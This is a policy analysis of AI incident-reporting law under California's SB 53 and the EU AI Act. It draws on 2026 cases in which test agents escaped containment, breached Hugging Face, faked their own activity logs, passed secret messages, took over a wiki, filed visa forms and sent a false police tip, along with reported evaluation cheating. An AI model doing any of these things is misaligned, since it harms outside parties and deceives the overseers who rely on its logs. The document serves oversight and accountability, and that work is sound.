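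This trigger requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which might be enough. Arnold and Llerena also considered a more innocent reading, that the agents were just using every available means to solve the task. In July, no public evidence showed that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, the independent report found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs is much closer to what most people mean by deception than bypassing restrictions or using stolen answers.

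The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is worded more narrowly than that. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably satisfies this requirement, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking in a contained environment and, as far as they could tell, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

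Finally, the conduct must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. A breach with limited financial losses and no injuries is far less severe than an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions. The breach could still meet this element, because the statutory definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach involved both, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the breach demonstrated a risk of more breaches like it, not of a disaster on the scale described in the law.

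Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether the law covered the event. But on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, a state agency, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The evidence about faked logs was published 16 days later. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has since announced an investigation into the breach.

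Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a report depend on facts that only an investigation can establish, even though a report is meant to start that investigation. The dates here illustrate the problem. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day limit expired on 4 August, and a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July. The outside investigators published their findings on deception in late August. OpenAI had its own logs and could have known more much sooner, but it too needed weeks to complete its review.

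### Two readings of the EU's AI Act

The EU's definition of a serious incident does not mention deception or catastrophe. The dispute in the EU is mainly about whether the AI Act applies to a model that is being tested.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the Centre for European Policy, that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and he reads the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) as applying only to models already on the market. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so he sees no clear channel for reporting the breach to the AI Office. He considers the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

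In contrast, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable, although future incidents may not be. One reason, given by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, is that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, so its developer had to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI's August report shows that the model's part was not trivial, since its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

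If this is the right reason, the duty to report depended on which models OpenAI happened to include in its test. If it had tested only the research model, the same breach might have been exempt. OpenAI has also said it never intended to release that model, so an exemption that lasts until release might never end. A developer could keep its most capable model in-house for years without having to file any reports about it.

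The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could support a narrow reading of it. MLex (2026) noted that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but its test affected Hugging Face's real servers. The AI Office could reasonably decide that the exemption does not cover what a model does outside the test environment.

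Even if the Act applied, the breach would have to meet its definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The intrusion may have been a serious harm to property, and if the private data included personal information, it may also have breached obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is easier to apply because it has a separate five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days ran from 20 July, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July.

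Since OpenAI did notify the AI Office, nobody had to settle these questions at the time. They came up again in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests suggest that the Office believes it has authority over such events. Küsters has proposed that the Commission specify, in the Code or in guidance, how developers should report serious incidents from pre-release tests, which would be simpler than litigation.

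### A dormant wiki and 20 visa applications

The Hugging Face breach was at least close to the thresholds. Two other cases from 2026 fell much further below them.

In May, OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and used it to exchange messages. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. A week later, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software package registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not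 confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

SB 53 did not cover the wiki episode, according to Mission Local. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported it in the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as confirming the report but refusing to say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv later stated that OpenAI did not report the episode. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Regnier says only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The confusion may partly come from the company's separate report about Hugging Face. The Commission confirmed that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident but had received no formal report of it. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting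 "serious incident" narrowly.

A narrow interpretation would be defensible for the wiki, because a few volunteers may have lost an old website, which is hard to call serious harm to property. The Code of Practice also sets each deadline for a particular kind of harm or security breach, so a developer that wanted to report a similar incident would not know which deadline to follow.

Anthropic's case involved even less harm. Its testers had given Claude Haiku 4.5 tasks to perform on random websites and told it not to create accounts or make purchases. The model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The tip included no contact details and was marked as spam.

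During Anthropic's tests, AI agents also submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's public website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and the other 19 to August, and reports that officials had processed none of them when they were discovered. The applications were incomplete, and the agents submitted them after practice environments had failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

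These events seem to meet none of the legal tests. An unfinished visa form injures nobody and does not demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe. The state laws may not apply to Haiku models, which are Anthropic's smallest and may fall below the computing threshold. Yet the Philadelphia police called the delay in telling them unacceptable, and the White House responded by demanding that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately. Both authorities evidently wanted to hear about events far below the statutory thresholds.

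| Case | Who made it public | Time from event to publication | State laws | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days for the breach, 10 for OpenAI's role | Below the threshold, according to Cal OES | OpenAI reported it; analysts dispute whether it had to |
| DSEwiki, May | Outside researchers | More than 3 months | Not covered | Accounts of a report conflict |
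| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | More than 3 months | Probably not covered | AI Office aware, but no formal report |
| Visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | More than 4 months for the first | Probably not covered | Probably not a serious incident |

### Why report an event that harmed nobody?

Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers have to report only deaths and enormous losses, governments will learn little that they don't already know, because a disaster on that scale would be in the news before a developer filed a report. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. They would also include events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security.

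*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, recommends extending mandatory schemes to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had breached and the developers' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public did not learn of the incidents through them.

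Events at OpenAI in May are good evidence for this position. By the end of the month, a team there had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses within 72 hours, its report would have been due by early June. With a 15-day limit, it would have been due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A quarterly summary would have been much less useful, because one covering April to June could not have been complete until the end of June. Even if OpenAI had sent it immediately, the authorities would have had only about ten days before the break-in.

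An early report might not have prevented the breach, since a state emergency office may not have known how to interpret agents leaving notes in a software package service. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to write the report, and a manager would probably have had to approve it. This might have alerted leaders who, by OpenAI's account, didn't recognise the problem when they restarted the evaluations in July.

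Another argument for including internal use is that a reporting duty that began at release would miss the period before it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities could be used in attacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced. Arnold and Llerena expect internal models to be more capable than public ones and to run with fewer safeguards.

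The state laws partly cover internal use, mainly through large developers' regular summaries of catastrophic risk. But an incident during internal use must still meet the same four-part definition. The events of May would have appeared in a summary only if OpenAI had connected them with catastrophic risk, which it had not done at the time.

Developers can disclose such events voluntarily. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six cases from the previous six months in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. But companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet, as Arnold and Llerena point out. When KQED reviewed the public record in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED noted that other developers might also have had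 incidents to disclose, and Meta has since publicised one of its own.

This may help explain why OpenAI changed its position on regulation. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. After the breach, OpenAI's leaders publicly called on the state to strengthen SB 53. They may have learned from the experience, but a company that already discloses its incidents also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same.

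### What would a lower threshold cost?

Cal OES defends the current threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the state did not design SB 53 to capture "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company. This is a fair point about ordinary attacks, since the state would learn nothing about AI from a report that a criminal tricked an AI company into paying a false invoice. It is less convincing for the Hugging Face breach, in which the company's own models carried out the attack. Legislators could easily write a rule that covers attacks by a company's own models but excludes ordinary fraud.

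The number of reports is a more serious difficulty. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of incidents were harmless and fewer than 1% caused major harm. With the same proportions, 1,000 AI incidents would produce 1,000 reports if every incident had to be reported, 180 if only harmful ones did, and fewer than 10 if only those causing major harm did.

| Reporting threshold | Reports from 1,000 incidents | Compared with major harm only |
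|---|---|---|
| Major harm | Fewer than 10 | 1 |
| Any harm | 180 | More than 18 times as many |
| Any harm or a near miss | 1,000 | More than 100 times as many |

An office that expected five reports of major harm a year would therefore receive more than 500 reports if it also asked for lesser harms and near misses. That is about ten a week, and most would describe events in which nobody was hurt. Officials reading them all might miss the important ones, and the office would need more staff.

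The share of near misses could easily be higher for AI than for hospitals, because a developer can run the same test thousands of times and models misbehave in tests quite often. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every such attempt counted as a near miss, the number of reports would mostly reflect how much testing a company did, and the most careful developers would look the most dangerous because they test the most.

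Such a rule could also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments turn up, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to do them badly or not at all. They suggest minimum requirements for the assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that they are not punished for finding problems.

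The number of reports also depends on what counts as one event. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but one report would be more useful than 700. The 17,000 wiki posts also make one incident. Anthropic's visa applications could be 20 incidents, two (one for each month) or one. Grouping events with a common cause into a single report could reduce the total as much as a higher threshold would, and authorities would still learn about every type of event.

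OpenAI published six reports in six months under its voluntary framework, grouping and selecting the cases itself. Ten developers reporting at that rate would send about 120 reports a year, which a small office could probably read. A legal duty to report every near miss would certainly produce more.

The burden on companies also depends on the length of each report. Arnold and Llerena argue that because the state laws require so little in each report, legislators can include more kinds of events and reserve the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. During a live incident, they would accept a simple notice and let the company provide details after it has dealt with the problem. They would also allow periodic reports for many events that need no rapid response. GovAI's brief similarly recommends independent investigations only for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

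Another option is to leave early warnings out of the formal system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, in which a developer might informally brief an agency on a new capability or the first results of internal testing. Informal briefings are quick, and a company may speak more freely in them than in a legal document. But they depend on the company recognising that it has something worth sharing and choosing to share it. The public did not hear about the wiki for more than three months, and then only because outsiders had found the posts.

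### Triggers that a developer can check quickly

Much of the difficulty with the state laws comes from requiring developers to judge deception and catastrophic risk within days. Legislators could instead base the trigger on facts that an engineer can check in the logs. For example, they could require a report when a model acts on a computer system outside the developer's control in a way the system's owner had not allowed. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, the wiki and the visa applications, as well as RubyGems if the researchers are right about what the agents tried to do there. It would not cover a model that cheats or lies inside a test environment.

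The rule would need limits, because agents visit websites constantly and will often ignore some part of a site's terms of use. It would also fail to cover many near misses in ordinary use. In the hypothetical clinic case, the software firm had given the coding model access to the patient records, so the failed attempt to delete them would not count as an action on an outsider's system. Such near misses probably need a separate rule, perhaps with periodic reports from the companies that build products on the models.

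A second trigger could be a breach of containment. A developer knows which agents it has cut off from the internet and from each other, so it could report any breach of those restrictions, whether or not the agent reached anyone else's system. Under this trigger, OpenAI would have had a breach to report in late May. Developers may object that minor breaches are common in testing, and they are well placed to know. The rule could therefore require prompt notice when an agent reaches the internet and a quarterly list of lesser breaches.

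As under the existing laws, the reporting period would start only when the developer noticed the event. For Anthropic's visa application from May, it would have started about four months late.

Any list of triggers will also go out of date. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency limited power to revise the list, because reports are most valuable when they describe something new. If escapes from test environments become common and well understood, the agency could move them from urgent notices to periodic reports and spend the time saved on events that developers are seeing for the first time.

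## What should a report contain, and what evidence must be kept?

California's SB 53 requires only the date, the grounds for reporting, a short statement and whether the model was in internal use. A developer can meet these requirements without naming the model, describing what it had been asked to do, or estimating how many other customers run the same version. Four longer lists of fields would give officials more information, but a developer can complete them only if it kept the right logs before the incident.

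### Four longer lists

The European Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists nine items. The first report must cover seven of them:

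- the start and end dates;
- the harm and its victims;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material available on the model's involvement;
- the developer's response so far and its plans;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

The other two items can wait for later reports. One is an analysis of root causes, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The other is any related patterns found through monitoring, such as near misses. The Code does not require a report for a near miss alone, but the AI Office may learn of one this way after a similar event has caused harm.

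In September 2025, the European Commission had issued a separate draft template for high-risk systems (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), which is easy to confuse with the one for general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues describe the high-risk template as requesting a serial or batch number and firmware version, which are not among the nine items for general-purpose models.

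The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wanted one incident-reporting format that any country could use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) took 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the model's name and version, and the developer's name are optional. This suits a form for the public, who may not know which model a product uses. An authority that adopts the format for developers should make those fields compulsory, as the framework allows, because developers have that information.

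*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists what reports should contain under mandatory schemes. The list covers near misses as well as incidents. It is most detailed on severity, with seven factors that include whether anyone can undo the harm and whether the people affected could challenge or opt out of the system's output. Developers would also attach technical documents describing the model, its evaluation and its training data. Dixon and Frase leave the design of a severity scale to later research.

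Sidhu and colleagues published the newest of the four, a draft form for initial and follow-up reports. It is the only one with a way to mark a date as known, estimated or unknown.

| Information | SB 53 | Commission, general-purpose models | OECD | Dixon and Frase | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Date of incident | Start and end | First known occurrence (optional) | Start and end | Start, detection and end |
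| Model | Not required | Model involved | Name and version (optional) | Technical documents on system, model and data | Name and version |
| Use and settings | Internal use only | Inputs and failed safeguards, by the final report | Task, autonomy and breadth of deployment (optional) | Purpose, sector and existing safeguards | Intended use; actual use, autonomy, tools and safeguards (optional) |
| Harm | Only as a reason the event qualifies | Harm and victims | Type and severity; amount (optional) | Type and seven severity factors | Type and affected parties; numbers (optional) |
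| Cause | Not required | Chain of events, then root cause | Link between system and incident | Technical and other factors | Suspected factors |
| Response | Not required | Actions taken, planned and recommended | Actions taken (optional) | Actions taken | No separate field |

Deadlines under SB 53 and the Code depend on when the developer learned of the incident or of its model's part in it, but neither SB 53's four facts nor the Code's nine items include that date. An official could not tell from the required information whether a report was late. The high-risk draft, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), avoids this problem with separate fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected, and when the company realised it was reportable.

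### What officials do with the answers

An official who opens a report must first triage it, which means deciding how urgent it is based on the type and severity of the harm and whether the harm is continuing. The end date should show whether the harm is continuing, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end date" could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In the hypothetical clinic case, the developer might correct its coding model on Tuesday while patients kept taking wrong doses until Friday.

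Finding the cause takes much more detail. OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face using "zero-days", flaws unknown to whoever is responsible for patching them. Hugging Face never used the term. It described a weakness in a configuration file and a dataset loader that ran code supplied to it. Soon after the breach, Cameron pointed out in *The five-day gap* that the loader might have been working as documented. If the agents discovered new flaws, the breach is evidence of advanced hacking ability. If they used a documented feature, it is mostly evidence that Hugging Face had left its systems exposed. A brief statement that "our agents breached another company" would be true in either case, so it would not be enough to identify the cause.

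To estimate whether an incident will recur, officials need to know the model version, the settings, and how often the same conditions arise elsewhere. Dixon and Frase include the size of the exposed population in a report, but expect that investigators will often have to establish it later. Warnings to other companies need details that let them recognise the problem in their own products, such as the tool the model was using. The OECD framework has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident. Officials would have to check these steps for anything useful to attackers before circulating them.

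Authorities can only compare reports that describe events in the same terms. An earlier CSET paper found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Tick-boxes make reports more consistent, but their options go out of date quickly. The draft form by Sidhu and colleagues lists facial recognition and autonomous vehicles as options for a system's intended use, but not coding, so many of today's agents would be recorded as "other".

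### Why reports come in stages

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still working out whether the breach had affected customers' data. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it also did not know which model had attacked it, or whether the model was hosted by a company or was an open-weight model that somebody was running. OpenAI published its technical findings five weeks after connecting its agents to the attack. If a rule had required a full explanation within 72 hours, the report would have contained guesses. Waiting for the findings would have left officials uninformed until OpenAI published them.

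The Code's staged reports suit such cases, and a developer that lacks some of the information must record what is missing. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the authority give each incident a number, so that later reports can be linked to the first. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the Commission's template for general-purpose models has no obvious field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The draft template for high-risk systems has one. Without such a field or an incident number, an official who receives three reports of similar failures may not know whether they describe one incident or several.

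California, which does not require follow-up reports, may receive only the first stage.

### One incident on two forms

Suppose the coding model in the clinic case deletes the medication records on 9 March 2027, and the software firm tells the developer on 12 March. Suppose also that the model is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and that the developer takes "loss of control" to include an agent deleting files against its user's wishes. This report would satisfy California's requirements:

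| Required fact | Answer |
|---|---|
| Date | 9 March 2027 |
| Why the event qualifies | Loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily injury |
| Short plain statement | An AI coding agent deleted medication records at a clinic. A patient then took the wrong dose and needed hospital treatment. |
| Internal use | No |

A fuller report, combining fields from the four longer lists, might look like this at its first and last stages:

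| Question | First notice, 15 March | Final report, 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Model M, version unknown | Model M, version 4.1, in use since 2 February |
| What did the user request? | Unknown | More disk space, by clearing one named folder |
| What did the agent do? | Deleted medication records | Sent one delete command that reached outside the folder |
| What access did it have? | Unknown | Permission to delete live records, which the firm had granted on 1 March |
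| Which safeguards were on? | Confirmation before deletion (estimated) | None; the firm had turned confirmation off on 1 March |
| Who suffered harm? | One patient | One patient, in hospital for two days; 212 patients' records lost for a day |
| Were there earlier signs? | None known | A failed deletion at another clinic on 6 February |
| Who else is exposed? | Unknown | 25 clinics where the agent can delete live records |
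| Can the developer reproduce it? | Not yet tested | Yes, in 4 of 1,000 trials |
| What has the company done? | Suspended the agent at this clinic | Withdrawn the permission at all 25 clinics |

The short form shows that a patient was harmed, but an official needs the longer one to judge whether it will happen again. If each of the 25 clinics makes two such requests a week, the agent receives 50 a week. At 4 deletions per 1,000 requests, that means an average of one deletion every five weeks unless somebody withdraws the permission. Because this rate is based on only four deletions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between one every two weeks and one every 18 weeks.

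The longer report also changes who has to act. The phrase "loss of control of a frontier model" suggests that only the model was at fault, but the software firm had granted the permission and turned off the confirmation step eight days before the deletion. If other firms using version 4.1 were told this, they could check both settings the same afternoon.

The first notice contains few of these answers. It mainly helps officials decide what to ask next, and "who else is exposed?" would be a good question for the first phone call. A developer could include all ten answers in its statement on California's form, but its lawyers are unlikely to volunteer them when two sentences would satisfy the law.

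### Records that have to exist beforehand

Nobody could complete the final report from memory. act legal explains the Commission's reasoning: by the time a developer learns of an incident, the relevant information is often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost". Developers therefore have to collect it continuously. Reconstructing what an agent did takes at least these records:

- the exact model version, including any fine-tuning and the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's request);
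- the full sequence of prompts and outputs;
- every tool call, meaning each command the agent sent to other software, with its time and result;
- the accounts and permissions the agent held;
- which safeguards were running, and at what settings.

Sidhu and colleagues add a dated history of changes, such as model updates, new tools and the approvals for each deployment. In the clinic case, this history would show what the firm changed on 1 March.

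A report that gives only the model's name can mislead. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* uses "model" to mean the relevant version, since one model may have many versions with different tools or safeguards. A report on the Hugging Face breach that named only GPT-5.6 Sol would have implied that the public product had overcome its safeguards, when OpenAI had deliberately left them off, as Cameron stresses.

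Once someone suspects an incident, the first job is to preserve the evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on an online forum, sets aside the first six hours for this. The response team would secure the logs, record the model and evaluation versions, restrict access, and document the prompts and outputs in full before settling on an explanation. This seems sensible, since a company that decides early that it has a networking fault may keep only its network logs.

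### How long to keep logs, and how to protect them

Signatories to the Code must keep information gathered for serious-incident reporting for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. This rule does not clearly cover the ordinary logs of an agent that nobody yet suspects. SB 53's reporting section has no retention rule for logs. GovAI recommends that legislators specify which data developers must preserve.

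The cases from 2026 suggest keeping logs for at least six months. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack 69 days after the agents had left their first message. If it had deleted logs after 30 days, it would have lost the earliest evidence. Anthropic discovered its first stray visa application more than four months after the agent submitted it, so even 90 days would have been too short. Six months would have covered both cases, although other harms could take longer to surface.

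Logs are also less useful if nobody can run the model any more. The Code requires signatories to keep a description of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for ten years after release, but investigators need the model itself to rerun tests. In the clinic case, the developer would need version 4.1 to repeat the deletion test 1,000 times.

Investigators must also be able to trust the logs. Sidhu and colleagues recommend formats that make unauthorised changes detectable, limits on who can open the logs, and a record of everyone who does. One common method is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. The system calculates each log entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

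*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry and H is the hash function. If somebody edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash after the edit, so the company should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider, such as an auditor, who does not need to see any of the entries.

A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their own activity logs. The software that records an agent's commands should therefore run on an account that the agent cannot use.

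### Which model did it?

Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack from its own evidence. It ran its own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, which let it rebuild the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, according to SecurityBrief UK. Its chief executive suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated, Cameron writes, but only OpenAI's own investigation confirmed this.

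More events of the same kind might not have helped identify the model, because a server's log records which commands arrived and what they did, and two models can send the same command. The attacking agents also worked from many short-lived computing environments and used public services to coordinate, so their network addresses were of little help in identifying them. OpenAI held the records that connected the commands to a particular model. Attribution generally needs both the victim's logs and the developer's records, so either the victim has to find the right developer or the developer has to notice that something is missing from its own account of events.

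The victim may also have its own legal deadlines. Cameron points out that it may have to notify clients, insurers or the police before it knows whether it faces a criminal, a foreign state or a laboratory's test. An incident form should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer. The draft form by Sidhu and colleagues requires the model's name and version and has no "unknown" option for either, so Hugging Face would have struggled to complete it on 16 July.

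GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents. One way to do this would be an agent identifier, a number that the developer assigns to each run of an agent, much like a number plate. A gateway that the agent cannot alter would add the number to every external request the agent makes, with a digital signature to prevent forgery. The website receiving the request would store the number in its ordinary logs. If something went wrong, the site's owner would pass the number to the developer or an authority, and the developer would look up the run, the model version and the settings.

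This would probably have worked for the visa applications. Anthropic's agents had web access in their tests, so their requests could have passed through such a gateway, and the State Department could have traced the first form to Anthropic in May. It would have been less reliable for Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service for downloading software packages, so their requests would have carried an identifier only if OpenAI had also put a gateway on that route. Criminals who run open-weight models would leave the identifier out.

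Developers publish little about how they trace outputs back to their source. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of 11 companies and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly commit to doing so. Some of the other nine may well have tracing methods that they do not publicise. NVIDIA's framework describes watermarks, which are hidden patterns that software can detect in a model's output. These may help with an image or a long text, but a one-line command to a server has little room for a pattern.

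### Privacy and cost

Keeping complete logs adds to the privacy problems of monitoring, because several months of stored conversations would attract thieves. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. They also concede that their principles conflict, because investigators can trace less when a developer keeps less data.

Developers need not keep all records for the same length of time. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications were running the developers' own tests, so the logs should contain little private information about the public. Developers could keep such logs for a long time with little risk to privacy, and doing so would cover the most alarming incidents of 2026. For customers' agents, developers could keep tool calls, permissions and safeguard settings longer than the surrounding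 conversations. In the clinic case, those records would show the deletion and the missing confirmation step without storing any patient's history, provided the software left patient data out of the recorded commands.

Ordinary chats could be kept for the shortest period, with deletion paused when a complaint or an automatic filter points to a problem. This protects users but hinders investigators, because if a harm was slow and spread over many users, most of the evidence would be deleted before anyone thought to preserve it.

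Analysing logs creates a further risk, because they may contain stolen passwords. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which according to Cameron also kept the attack data and credentials inside the company.

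Storing logs would probably cost less than securing them and paying people to examine them. Suppose a developer handles 500 million conversations a day at 20 kilobytes each, or 10 terabytes a day. Six months of logs would take up about 1,800 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost $36,000 a month, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Agents' logs are longer, so the real cost could be many times higher and still be affordable.

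The burden is heavier for a small company such as the clinic's software firm, which may have no security staff but holds the only record of the permissions it changed. The earlier CSET paper recommends exploring automatic collection of technical data. Software that recorded the model version, time and permissions whenever an agent's command failed would save such a firm most of the work and might have drawn attention to the failed deletion on 6 February.

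## Who should receive reports, and who should investigate?

The recipient of an incident report affects what happens next. A regulator can fine a company and an emergency agency can send help, but they may not be able to work out why a model misbehaved. In a September 2026 article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena wrote that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach. As far as they knew, the only people who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

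### Seven choices

Wei and Heim describe any reporting system by seven dimensions. The table applies them to US aviation's voluntary system and to California's SB 53.

| Dimension | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Elements of both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Aviation staff, to NASA | Developers and the public, to Cal OES |
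| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
| Stage | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Hazards as well as incidents | Mostly harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes it | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Published safety information | Possible sharing, annual summary |

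The choices depend on one another. For example, an agency that wants to ask follow-up questions cannot accept fully anonymous reports, and one that wants to hear about near misses has to convince people that it is safe to admit them.

Wei and Heim studied nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified individual reporting systems in only seven, because reporting in healthcare and workplace safety is spread across hospitals and employers. Where companies must report, they usually report severe harm to a regulator. According to one estimate, device manufacturers that are legally required to report supply 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database.

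*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024) gives a similar example from road transport. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. It then ordered companies to report such crashes, and recorded 522 in under two years. The two figures are not directly comparable, since recording a crash takes much less work than investigating one, but Lee Dixon and Frase think the order probably contributed to the rise.

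A single reporting channel rarely catches every incident. One study estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had also filed. AI incidents probably need several channels too, because the clinic, the software firm and the developer in the hypothetical case each know something different. But too many channels can make the data impossible to combine. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

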